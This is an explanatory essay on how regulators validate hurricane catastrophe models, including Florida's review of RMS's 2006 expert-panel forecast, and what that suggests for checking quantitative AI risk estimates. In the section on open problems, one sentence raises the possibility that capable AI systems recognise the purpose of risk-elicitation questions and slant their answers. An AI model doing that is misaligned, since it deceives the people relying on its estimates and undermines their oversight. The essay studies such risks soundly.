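# What the regulation of insurance catastrophe models suggests for validating AI risk estimates

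## Catastrophe models and why regulators review them

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that estimates how often disasters of each size will occur and what they will cost. Most models cover natural perils such as hurricanes, earthquakes and floods, though the Personal Finance Society's *Catastrophe modelling* notes that some cover terrorism. Specialist firms, called vendors, build the models and license them to insurers. In the United States, each state regulates the property insurance sold within its borders, and Florida and California also examine some of the models that insurers use to justify their prices.

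### Why past claims cannot price a hurricane

An insurer can price car insurance from recent claims because accidents are common and their number changes little from year to year. Hurricanes are too rare for this method, and the property in their path changes between storms.

The actuary David Chernick, in *Pricing the Hurricane Peril*, counted 176 hurricane landfalls on the Gulf and Atlantic coasts of the United States between 1899 and 1996. Landfalls ranged from 14 to 27 a decade, and those of major hurricanes, Category 3 or higher on the five-step Saffir-Simpson scale, from 4 to 10. Frequencies vary more within single states. Texas had 0.43 landfalls a year from 1920 to 1949 and 0.20 a year from 1950 to 1979, so an insurer relying on the previous thirty years of claims could have estimated about twice the frequency in 1950 as in 1980. In South Carolina, rates set in 1988 from 25 years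 of claims would have reflected a single hurricane, the small Category 1 storm Bob. The next year Hugo made landfall as a Category 4 storm near Charleston, where no major hurricane on record had landed.

A longer record helps estimate how often catastrophes happen, but its older losses are a poorer guide to what one would cost today. *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (Clark 1986), which set out the method vendors still use, gives the 1906 San Francisco earthquake as an example. The earthquake caused $364 million of losses, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars. Some estimates for a repeat exceeded $30 billion because, besides inflation, there had been changes in where people lived, the buildings and the cost of repairs.

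Actuaries had known of the difficulty for decades. Chernick traced warnings in their professional journals back to 1951, when actuaries were advised to fall back on underwriting judgement. In 1959 another writer warned that the ten years of claims insurers then used might include an abnormal number of hurricanes, but offered no solution. Later remedies were to use at least twenty years of data and to supplement a state's record with regional data. Both remedies still treated past storms as a sample of all possible storms.

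### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck just south of Miami on 24 August 1992, 17 years after the previous major hurricane landfall in Florida, according to Verisk's *Twenty five years after Hurricane Andrew AIR analyzes the impact*. Insured losses came to $15.5 billion. Lecomte and Gahagan (1998) reported in *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* that, before Andrew, many weather experts had thought the worst possible American hurricane would cost insurers less than $10 billion. They counted nine insurers that failed as a direct result of the storm. A tenth failed when Florida's guaranty fund charged the surviving companies for the failed insurers' unpaid claims.

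Chernick calculated how Andrew changed the premiums produced by the old method. Before Andrew, the average Florida homeowner's premium was about $260, including $4 for hurricanes, based on twenty years without a major hurricane loss. Adding one more year of data to the same formula raised the indicated premium to $434, including $170 for hurricanes. The danger to a given house had not changed, so at least one of the two hurricane figures had to be badly wrong, but no one could tell which from the claims record.

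Clark's firm, Applied Insurance Research (AIR), had been selling an alternative since 1987. Clark said in *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (Johnson, 2017) that it had about 30 clients when Andrew hit. Within hours of landfall, AIR sent them an estimate of $13 billion in insured losses. Reactions ran from "skepticism to outrage", an AIR executive told Business Insurance (2012), but the final figure was even higher.

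The episode made the reputation of catastrophe models, although it tested only part of one. AIR produced its estimate after Andrew had arrived, when the storm's track and strength were largely known. Coming 16% below the final bill is good evidence about the model's calculation of damage from a given storm, but not about its estimate of how often such storms occur, which insurance prices depend on. Writing for the vendor twenty years later, Churney and Ma (2012) cited the more relevant fact that AIR's 1992 catalogue of simulated storms already included Florida hurricanes with insured losses above $40 billion. Three months after Andrew, Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew’s Message to Insurers*, wrote that it was "not the 'Big One'" and that a severe hurricane on Long Island and in New England could cost well over $20 billion. Clark had a commercial interest in the models, but it was easy to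 check the core of the argument, that Andrew was about as intense as Hugo and hit a far more populous place.

Insurers, reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and rating agencies then adopted the models, as did the Insurance Services Office, which supplied many insurers with advisory figures for their rates. By 1996 it had decided to replace its claims-based wind procedure with a simulation. Chernick argued for the change on the grounds that a simulation uses the houses an insurer covers today, includes landfalls that have never happened, and produces estimates that do not change sharply after each storm. The estimates stay stable only if the vendor does not change its assumptions.

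### The three modules

Most catastrophe models have the same architecture. *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida*, by the Federal Reserve economist Erik Heitfield (2026), divides it into a hazard module, a vulnerability module and a financial module.

The hazard module produces the event set, a catalogue of simulated disasters, each with a yearly rate. Clark's 1986 model, for example, simulated 2,000 years of hurricanes using Monte Carlo simulation, which means repeating random draws many times. For each year, the model drew the number of landfalling hurricanes from a probability distribution fitted to the 86 years from 1900 to 1985, 26 of which had no landfalls. It then drew a landfall point for each storm. Some stretches of coast had no recorded hurricanes, and Clark did not want to treat them as safe, so the model spread the historical counts over neighbouring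 stretches. It also drew each storm's central pressure, radius of strongest winds, forward speed and angle to the coast, and used these to calculate wind speeds for each ZIP code on the storm's path.

Even this step involves judgement. Meteorologists set the upper and lower limits of the storm variables "somewhat subjectively", in Clark's words. All the vendors with models approved in Florida now start from the same federal database of Atlantic storm tracks, which goes back to the 1850s, but each applies its own adjustments. Some give older storms less weight because they think the climate has changed. The National Hurricane Center can also revise the record, as it did when it raised Hurricane Andrew from Category 4 to Category 5.

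The vulnerability module estimates damage from wind speed or water depth. Its curves relate the force at a site to the share of a building's value that will be lost, and they account for construction type, height and sometimes protective features such as storm shutters. Vendors base the curves on past claims, engineering studies and expert opinion, in a mix that varies considerably between vendors. The module's output is the "ground-up" loss, which is the full cost of the damage regardless of who pays for it.

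The financial module calculates who pays for the damage. Suppose a storm does $30,000 of damage to a house whose policy has a $6,000 deductible. The owner pays the first $6,000 and the insurer pays the remaining $24,000, less anything it recovers from reinsurers. Some vendors also raise their estimates of repair costs at this stage, because builders and materials become scarce after a large disaster.

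### From simulated events to a 100-year loss

The table below is invented. It shows an event set of five hurricanes for an insurer that covers $10 billion of property. For simplicity, at most one of them can happen in any year, so the yearly rates can serve as probabilities.

| Event | Yearly rate | Insurer's loss ($ million) | Rate × loss ($ million) | Chance that a year's loss is larger than this |
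|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4% | 1,000 | 4.0 | 0% |
| B | 0.8% | 600 | 4.8 | 0.4% |
| C | 1.8% | 250 | 4.5 | 1.2% |
| D | 5.0% | 80 | 4.0 | 3.0% |
| E | 12.0% | 10 | 1.2 | 8.0% |
| All | 20.0% | | 18.5 | |

The average annual loss is the mean loss per year over all simulated years. Here it is the sum of the fourth column, $18.5 million. An insurer that collected this much each year for hurricanes would break even in the very long run, before expenses. The loss cost is the average annual loss per unit of insured value. For the $10 billion of insured property here, it is $1.85 for every $1,000. Loss costs allow comparisons between places and models regardless of portfolio size.

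The last column gives the exceedance probability, which is the chance that losses in a year will be larger than a given amount. Only A and B cost more than $250 million, so the exceedance probability at $250 million is 0.4% plus 0.8%, or 1.2%. The return period is one divided by that probability, or about 83 years.

Reading the column the other way gives the probable maximum loss, which is the loss at a chosen return period. The 100-year loss is the smallest amount that a year's loss has no more than a 1% chance of exceeding. The chance of exceeding $250 million is 1.2%, and the chance of exceeding $600 million is 0.4%, so the 100-year loss is $600 million. Despite the name "probable maximum loss", worse years are possible, as event A shows. A "100-year" loss also doesn't occur at regular intervals. An event with a 1% chance each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in thirty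 years.

A working model has far more events, so the gaps between losses are much smaller, and it allows several storms in one year. Its results have a similar shape, though. For a hypothetical company with $7.2 billion of insured property, Clark's model gave an average annual loss of $9 million and a 100-year loss of $118 million, about thirteen times as much.

### Chance variation and model uncertainty

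Even if the table is exactly right, 54% of twenty-year periods will include none of events A, B and C, which together account for 72% of the insurer's average annual loss. Better science cannot remove this chance variation.

Suppose a second vendor concludes from the same storm records that A and B are half as likely. The average annual loss falls from $18.5 million to $14.1 million, and the 100-year loss falls from $600 million to $250 million. The second drop is exaggerated because the table has only five events, but large losses are generally more sensitive to such choices than the mean is. More years of data would not soon show which vendor is right. Even a full century without either storm would be only weak evidence for the second table, since the probability of that is 30% under the first table and 55% under the second.

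The gap between the two vendors is model uncertainty, which appears when defensible models give different answers from similar data. Heitfield compared seven hurricane models approved for use in Florida and attributed their differences mainly to the developers' assumptions and judgements, since all had substantially the same data. Simulating more years, even a million, would not narrow the gap, because each model's results converge on the distribution of losses that its own assumptions imply. Clark wrote that thousands of simulated years would bring the results close to the "true" distribution, but strictly this holds only if the model's assumptions are correct.

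### Who uses the results, and what a regulator needs

Insurers use average annual losses to set prices and probable maximum losses to decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance to buy. Reinsurers price their own contracts from similar figures, and rating agencies consider catastrophe risk when they grade an insurer's financial strength. Public bodies also rely on the models. In 1996 one of Florida's insurers of last resort, with nearly 937,000 policies, estimated its 100-year loss at $4.8 billion. By February 1998 it had shed well over half of those policies, its estimated 100-year loss had fallen to $2.75 billion, and it had arranged enough financing to cover a hurricane loss of that size.

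State regulators see catastrophe models mostly in rate filings, which insurers submit to support the prices they want to charge. The usual legal test is that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Klein (1998), in *Regulation and Catastrophe Insurance*, explained why the law forbids rates that are too low as well as too high. An insurer can win customers by charging too little, and they find out only when it cannot pay their claims. It can also charge too much if people find it hard to compare policies. Financial rules that ignore catastrophes do not catch inadequate rates. Klein pointed out that all nine insurers ruined by Hurricane Andrew would have met the risk-based capital standards that state regulators adopted afterwards.

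A regulator can check a proposed rate for ordinary claims against past claims, but whether a hurricane rate is excessive or inadequate depends on the model, so the regulator has to evaluate the model too. In the invented example, a rate based on the first vendor's $18.5 million a year is excessive if the second vendor is right, and a rate based on the second vendor's $14.1 million is inadequate if the first is right.

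That is hard to do from the outside. Clark conceded in 1986 that "there are no actual data to compare to the model output", and argued that confidence in the results had to come from testing each assumption. But vendors regarded their assumptions as trade secrets, and Klein found that they were reluctant to disclose them in public rate proceedings. State insurance departments were also short of expertise, with 90 property and liability actuaries among them all. Florida responded in 1995 by creating an expert panel, the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, to review hurricane models. According to the Florida Statutes, this was partly "to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals". Regulators elsewhere may ask insurers to disclose which models they use, but according to Heitfield they do not typically certify or audit the models.

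Klein doubted that it was always feasible or necessary for regulators to approve such complicated filings in advance. Regulators might instead let insurers set their own rates and step in only where competition failed, which would also leave less room for political pressure to hold prices below cost. The case for this depends on insurers suffering when their hurricane estimates are bad, but for long periods they may benefit instead. Clark had warned that in a run of quiet years, competition for business in risky areas could drive the catastrophe part of the premium to zero. Until a storm arrived, the insurer with the most optimistic estimate would look like the most efficient one.

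AI risk estimates give the probability or expected size of large-scale harm from AI over a stated period. Like hurricane estimates, they concern rare or unprecedented events, often come from parties with an interest in the answer, and are used to make decisions. It is an open question whether methods for checking hurricane models would work on them, partly because hurricane modellers start with more than a century of recorded storms, so each step of the comparison has to be tested.

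## How estimates of AI catastrophe are produced

An AI risk estimate can come from one person's judgement, a survey of forecasters, a developer's report on its own systems, or an AI risk model. An AI risk model is an explicit chain of steps from an AI capability to a harm, with a number attached to each step. Some of these sources give a reviewer much more to examine than others.

### Judgements, surveys and developers' reports

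The simplest estimate is a number that someone states without showing how they reached it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 15% and considered this optimistic. A reviewer can ask which harm the number covers, by what date, and whether it assumes that governments and companies will act to prevent it, but has no working to check.

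Forecasting surveys collect such judgements using common definitions. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A reviewer can check whom the organisers asked, who answered, and how they worded the questions. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' published reasons and found little use of quantitative models, especially about what would happen once powerful AI existed. Surveying more people would reduce sampling error but not any error that all respondents share.

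Developers mostly report on capabilities. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds and specify which protections to add if tests show that an AI system can do some dangerous task. Some developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that capability tests don't measure how likely or how severe harm would be. They add that safety cases are not meant to cover every risk or to produce a number. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls for risk estimation by "state of the art" methods, but it doesn't define them. An outsider can assess a developer's reasoning from the report alone, but needs the developer's cooperation to repeat tests on unreleased systems.

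### The six-step method

An explicit risk model is meant to connect test results to harm, and few people have published one. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2025) models a single harm, self-spreading software that damages data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general six-step procedure.

The modellers first choose scenarios. For cyberattacks, they combined types of attacker, target and method into 560 possible scenarios. They kept a few that were plausible, resembled past attacks, and seemed likely to become easier with AI. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks, but think that wholly new ones will make up only a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

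The second step divides each scenario into factors that someone can estimate:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities that each stage succeeds, assuming the previous stage did. Dividing the attack into smaller stages makes each probability easier to estimate, but it also leaves out routes that nobody thought to list.

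In the third step, the modellers use incident reports and other historical data to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI. Specialists then review the estimates. To test the review, the modellers sent one expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This is a good sign, but it does not show that the other nine were right.

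In the fourth step, the modellers match each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems. They rank the tasks by difficulty and select about five. In the fifth step, they ask experts to estimate the factor, assuming that one of these tasks is the hardest an AI system can reliably do and that attackers have full access to the system. Repeating the question for each task produces a curve relating AI capability to risk. The experts follow the IDEA protocol, a form of expert elicitation in which they estimate alone, discuss their answers, and estimate again. Each answer consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between them.

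The last step combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage.

Modest increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in expected damage. As an invented example, suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups and the damage per success by 20% each, and the attempts per group and the success rate by 50% each, the expected damage more than triples, to $32.4 million a year. Errors in the estimates of these factors multiply in the same way.

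The spread of the simulated results describes the experts' uncertainty about average yearly damage, whereas a catastrophe model's loss distribution describes how losses vary from year to year. The method can therefore support a statement such as "we are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion", but it cannot estimate a 100-year loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates risk where rare, extreme losses matter most, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

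### Who supplied the cyber estimates

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, which required about 50 estimates from each expert per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give estimates as five invented cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked its estimates for implausible values.

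The researchers also ran the language model on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the human experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When multiplied together, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the model's did, in places by more than a factor of ten. No record of outcomes exists to show which estimates were more accurate. If the model's estimates were too low, the same bias probably affects the eight scenarios that no human group estimated.

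Some of the language model's answers were also inconsistent, with a lower risk for a more capable AI system even though the prompt specified that this system could also do all the easier tasks. In two scenarios, the total risk with the AI of 2025 was lower than the risk without AI. The explanation the model generated was that AI tools would get in the attackers' way, but Murray and colleagues found that part of the fall came from its ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline.

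This can happen because the method calculates the mean of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline value of some quantity is most likely 2 but could be anything from 1 to 15, so its mean is 4. An estimator who thinks AI raises the most likely value to 2.2, with a range of 1 to 3.4, produces a mean of 2.2. The most likely value has risen by 10%, but the calculated risk has almost halved. A reviewer who checked only the most likely values would miss the decrease.

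The human answers had problems too. One expert's value with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Some experts gave wide ranges when they disagreed with the group, while others were just as confident when they were far from its average.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the models can help set priorities. Even that use assumes that the language model's errors are similar across scenarios.

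### Writing scenarios and pricing them

The six-step method works best for attacks that already happen. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, are concerned with catastrophes that have never happened, including some that nobody has imagined. They start from a standard insurance formula, the compound Poisson model, in which the loss in a year is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The number of catastrophes that year, N, follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate, λ. Each Z is the severity of one catastrophe. The severities are independent of one another and of N, and they all come from the same distribution, with mean ξ. The mean yearly loss is λ × ξ.

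If catastrophes happen once in 50 years on average and cost $50 billion each, the mean loss is $1 billion a year. It is also $1 billion if they happen once in five years and cost $5 billion each. But the 100-year loss is $50 billion in the first case and $10 billion in the second, so someone who has to plan for a bad year needs to know the rate and the severity separately.

When there is a record of events, the estimated rate is the number of events divided by the number of years, and the estimated mean severity is the average loss. When no events have occurred, the estimated rate is zero and there are no losses to average. For such cases, Carpenter and colleagues propose using written scenarios. One team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including the points at which someone could have prevented it. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its rate and severity. The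 organisers multiply the two estimates, add the result to a running total, publish the scenario and the estimates, and commission another scenario. The two groups are separate so that the people who invent a frightening story don't also decide how likely it is.

The proposal has a precedent in the US government's terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers how much they would lose in a specified, hypothetical attack. However, the example that Carpenter and colleagues reproduce covers only losses, so it is a precedent for estimating severity but not for the harder task of estimating the rate.

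Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who ignores imagined catastrophes will underestimate the expected loss. The proof assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average. If underwriters consistently overestimate, each new scenario makes the total less accurate, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead a regulator to restrict AI without good reason.

Nothing also limits the combined rate of AI scenarios. In Clark's hurricane model, the rates of the simulated storms had to add up to a yearly total taken from the historical record, but AI scenarios have no such record. If a team writes ten versions of one scenario and underwriters give each its own rate, the estimated risk could grow tenfold even though the actual risk has not changed.

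### How the AI methods compare with the three modules

| Catastrophe model | Six-step method | Scenarios and underwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: events and their yearly rates | Scenarios, number of attackers, attempts per attacker | Written scenarios, each with a rate |
| Vulnerability: damage from a given event | Probability of success, damage per success | Severity of each scenario |
| Financial: who pays | None | None, though underwriters could estimate insured losses |

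AI risk estimates match the structure of catastrophe models only loosely. The probability that an attack succeeds depends on the attacker's skill as well as the target's defences, so it belongs partly to hazard and partly to vulnerability. The curve relating benchmark performance to risk resembles a vendor's curve relating wind speed to damage, except that vendors can fit theirs partly to insurance claims.

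Hurricane models and the two AI methods each have parts with no counterpart in the other. Neither AI method has a list of exposed property like the one an insurer feeds into a hurricane model, or a long record of events from which to set the overall rate. Hurricane models have no equivalent of the baseline without AI, because none is needed, and they have no attackers who change their methods when defences improve.

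### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. They start from the principle that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a number alone does not provide one. They then consider how a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic.

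One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. A car insurer can compare a driver with other drivers in the same city. Choosing a comparison always involves some judgement, but the candidates for human extinction caused by AI are only remotely similar to it. They include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of them shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

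An accepted theory could make up for missing cases. Scientists can estimate the risk from very large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can calculate the size at which an impact would ruin world agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of technical progress and of how governments will respond to it.

The remaining evidence is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success in predicting elections is weak evidence of skill in predicting AI extinction, and that scoring rules barely penalise people who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who predict separate sets of events. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which forecaster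 is better.

That figure depends heavily on the set-up. About 100,000 events are enough if both forecasters predict the same ones, and about 1,100 are enough if those events also all have true probabilities below 1%. A forecasting contest of that size is conceivable, but skill at forecasting rare floods or coups might not carry over to AI. The argument therefore depends mainly on the lack of comparable cases.

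Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weaker for narrower harms, which modellers can break into parts. Ransomware attacks are common enough to provide a baseline, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. An explicit model also partly provides the justification they ask for, because a critic can see which factor drives the result and dispute it. But the factors that describe the effect of AI still depend on judgement.

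Breaking a risk into parts can also miss how the parts affect one another. In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a reader asked whether a very profitable type of attack would attract far more attempts, and whether heavy losses would lead defenders to improve. The respondent agreed, but doubted that asking experts for the total risk directly would be better, because experts often interpret even narrow questions differently. For loss of control over AI, the harm at the centre of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, the same discussion describes a different, "more qualitative" approach.

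Another reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion a year and prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion. On expected cost alone, the rule is worthwhile if the catastrophe has more than a 1% chance of happening each year. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the probability were below 1%. Stating the estimate allows other people to challenge it, though it may still be inaccurate.

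Narayanan and Kapoor propose instead choosing policies that suit a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. One reader responded that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also work well if it is high. Some policies may do both, and for those the probability hardly matters. It matters most for burdensome restrictions, such as limits on openly releasing AI models, which are hard to justify if catastrophe is unlikely but may be hard to avoid if it is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want the restrictions.

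### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk. American aviation rules, for example, require failures that would prevent continued safe flight to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because risk thresholds refer to the harm itself. But they also considered them harder to apply reliably, so they advised developers to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on the latter.

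Newer proposals would use risk estimates more directly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events linked by conditional probabilities. The aim is to calculate whether a threat has crossed a threshold that would trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

Murray and colleagues would translate an overall limit into limits for representative scenarios, which requires knowing how much of the total risk those scenarios represent. Suppose the limit is $10 billion a year and the modelled scenarios add up to $4 billion. The total risk is within the limit only if those scenarios account for at least 40% of it, and nobody knows whether they do.

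### What modellers have not solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop of 22 experts. Some of its authors developed the six-step method and the Bayesian network approach, so some of the weaknesses it lists are in their own work.

The most basic difficulty is validation. Modellers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes in question have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. For example, a controlled trial could measure how much an AI system helps novices with one stage of an attack, and modellers could compare the result with their estimate. Modellers can also test whether small changes in the inputs produce large changes in the output, although a stable model can still be wrong.

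Most current models also treat their factors as independent, although a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related. An AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others, so an estimate that is too low for one stage is probably too low for the rest. If an attack has ten stages, estimating an 80% chance of success at each stage when the true figure is 90% gives an overall chance of 11% instead of 35%. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out.

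Because any set of scenarios is incomplete, workshop participants thought that many current estimates might be lower bounds. A lower bound can help people decide which defences to work on first, but it cannot show that an AI system is safe enough. The baseline of attacks without AI is also becoming harder to measure, because there will be less data on such attacks as attackers adopt AI in ways that outsiders cannot see.

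Language models could supply more estimates at low cost, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this would be circular, because the models would be assessing the same kind of system as themselves. More capable systems might recognise the purpose of the questions and slant their answers. Human experts are the main alternative, but few know both AI and the relevant field well, and they too struggle to give informed estimates without data to calibrate against.

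## Hurricane rates set by expert panel after 2005

In 2006 Risk Management Solutions (RMS), one of the three main vendors of hurricane models, stopped recommending the average frequency of hurricanes since 1900 as the basis for estimating losses. It replaced that average with a five-year forecast, which it had obtained by asking four scientists for their judgement.

### Why RMS abandoned the long-run average

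Three RMS employees gave the company's reasons in *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period* (Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood, 2007). The United States had averaged 1.2 hurricane landfalls a year from 1970 to 1994 and 2.2 a year since then. An average over the whole record is a good forecast only if there is no trend and the present is not an unusually active or quiet period. Scientists disagreed about whether the recent increase came from a natural cycle in ocean temperatures or from global warming, and the relevant part of the record depends on which explanation is right.

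RMS also distrusted purely statistical forecasts. It cited one from 2000, co-written by a future member of its panel, that gave less than a 3% chance of 15 or more American landfalls in five years. RMS instead used expert elicitation, already common in earthquake modelling, and chose a five-year horizon because this covered most insurance decisions and roughly one cycle of El Niño, the Pacific warming that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes.

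### The Bermuda panel

The panel met in October 2005, about six weeks after Hurricane Katrina. Its members were Jim Elsner, who studied hurricane statistics; Kerry Emanuel, a climate scientist; Tom Knutson, a hurricane modeller; and Mark Saunders, a seasonal forecaster. All four were attending a conference in Bermuda that RMS had helped sponsor, according to St. John's (2010) newspaper investigation, *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*.

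Lonfat and colleagues wrote that a panel should represent the range of views among scientists. They gave the four members' specialities but did not say how RMS had chosen them. St. John reported that all four thought hurricane activity was rising and that models could predict the change, which other specialists disputed.

RMS asked the scientists how many hurricanes to expect over the next five years in the Atlantic, on the American coast and in the Caribbean, and how long the recent activity would last. It gave them storm data but did not explain how its model would turn their answers into losses. This may have kept the financial consequences from influencing the scientists, but it also left them unsure what they were doing. Elsner told St. John that he realised only during the discussion that RMS wanted numbers for its model, and that "we were just winging it."

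For the whole Atlantic, the panel weighted the average since 1995 at 90% and the average since 1950 at 10%, which gave 3.9 major hurricanes a year. For American landfalls, each scientist estimated the probability that the rate would exceed various reference levels, such as the averages since 1900 and since 1995. RMS converted these probabilities into expected rates and averaged them. The choice of averaging method changed the results by only a few percent. Expected landfalls rose from 1.7 to 2.1 a year, and expected major landfalls from 0.66 to 0.9.

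RMS checked the second figure using the proportion of major Atlantic hurricanes that reach the American coast as major hurricanes. That proportion had been about 27% since 1950, and 27% of the panel's Atlantic forecast of 3.9 a year is about 1. But from 1995 to 2003 the proportion was only about 10%, which would have given 0.4 a year, well below the long-run average. Lonfat and colleagues expected the proportion to return to normal over decades, but the forecast was for five years. The check was also not independent, because it relied on the panel's own forecast.

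The four scientists' individual estimates varied by about 10% for all landfalls and less than 5% for major ones. That spread measures how closely they agreed, and it could be small even if they were all wrong. Suppose half of the specialists in a field think the rate is 0.66 and half think it is 0.9. A balanced panel would average 0.78. A panel drawn entirely from the second group would answer 0.9, which doubles the increase over 0.66, and its unanimous answers would not reveal the error caused by its selection.

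The panel also did not address where the extra storms would land, which mattered greatly for prices. Elsner's research suggested that activity would move north towards the Carolinas, but he said the facilitator told him there was no time to discuss it. Lonfat and colleagues confirmed that RMS set the regional pattern afterwards. St. John wrote that RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida. RMS itself reported that the largest increases were on Florida's east coast and in Georgia and the Carolinas.

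### Higher losses and the $82 billion figure

In March 2006 RMS announced that the new rates would raise average annual losses by 40% in Florida, the Southeast and along the Gulf coast, and by 25 to 30% further north (Claims Journal, 2006). Losses at return periods of 50 to 100 years generally rose by only 15 to 25%. A smaller rise is normal for these rarer losses. If every storm becomes 35% more frequent, the average annual loss rises by 35%, but the new 100-year loss is roughly the old 135-year loss, which usually exceeds the old 100-year loss by less than 35%.

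The same model update also changed the damage calculations, using claims from 2004 and 2005. *Understanding the Patterns & Complexity of U.S. Hurricane Model Changes* (Jensen, 2012), a presentation for the reinsurance broker Willis Re, described the vendors' improvements of 2006 and 2007 as mainly changes to damage estimates. The panel therefore caused only part of the total increase that insurers saw.

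St. John wrote that the new forecast created an $82 billion gap between the money insurers had and what they needed. That figure, the best known in the dispute, came from Peter Nakada, who ran RMS's consulting business. He found that the industry's 250-year hurricane loss was $55 billion higher under the new model than under the old one. He multiplied that increase by 1.5, assuming that insurers seeking strong credit ratings would hold capital equal to 150% of the 250-year loss. Nakada called this a "back of the envelope" calculation and said it was not the rating agencies' view, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Is the property-casualty insurance market undercapitalized by $82 billion?* (2006).

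The $82 billion is a hypothetical increase in the capital insurers would want to hold, not a hurricane loss or a rise in premiums. Nakada did not calculate it by adding up shortfalls at actual companies. It reflects both the panel's hurricane rates and the changes to damage estimates.

The forecast still affected prices, in some cases before RMS released the model in May 2006. St. John found that the rating agency A.M. Best adopted the five-year view in December 2005 and that at least six reinsurers were using the new numbers by January. Allstate raised its modelled hurricane losses by 41% with a "climate cycle" adjustment, which it mentioned briefly in a 4,000-page rate filing.

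### Florida's objections and the rival vendors

RMS submitted the five-year version to the Florida commission that reviews hurricane models. The commission's reviewers concluded that it failed several standards, and RMS withdrew it in May 2007 instead of asking for a second visit. Howard Eagelfeld, a commission member, said the reviewers were concerned about how RMS had selected the scientists and about some of the questions. The reviewers also could not verify that the elicitation method was acceptable, according to Insurance Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007). In a draft of their report, which St. John obtained, they also asked why RMS had invited so few people.

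A month later the commission accepted a version based on the average since 1900. RMS complained that the standards did not suit forward-looking models. Eagelfeld said no rule automatically excluded a five-year forecast, but the science had to be sound. That September the commission adopted standards that allowed vendors to give some years more weight if they justified it from accepted research and compared the results with the full record (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, *Report of Activities*, 2007).

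Consumer groups called the forecast a pretext for raising prices, while RMS's chief executive, Hemant Shah, thought Florida was suppressing a credible estimate to keep insurance affordable. In *The Prediction Racket*, a doctoral thesis on Florida's hurricane insurance, Weinkle (2013) concluded that people used models as political tools because they had no way to judge the models' scientific quality.

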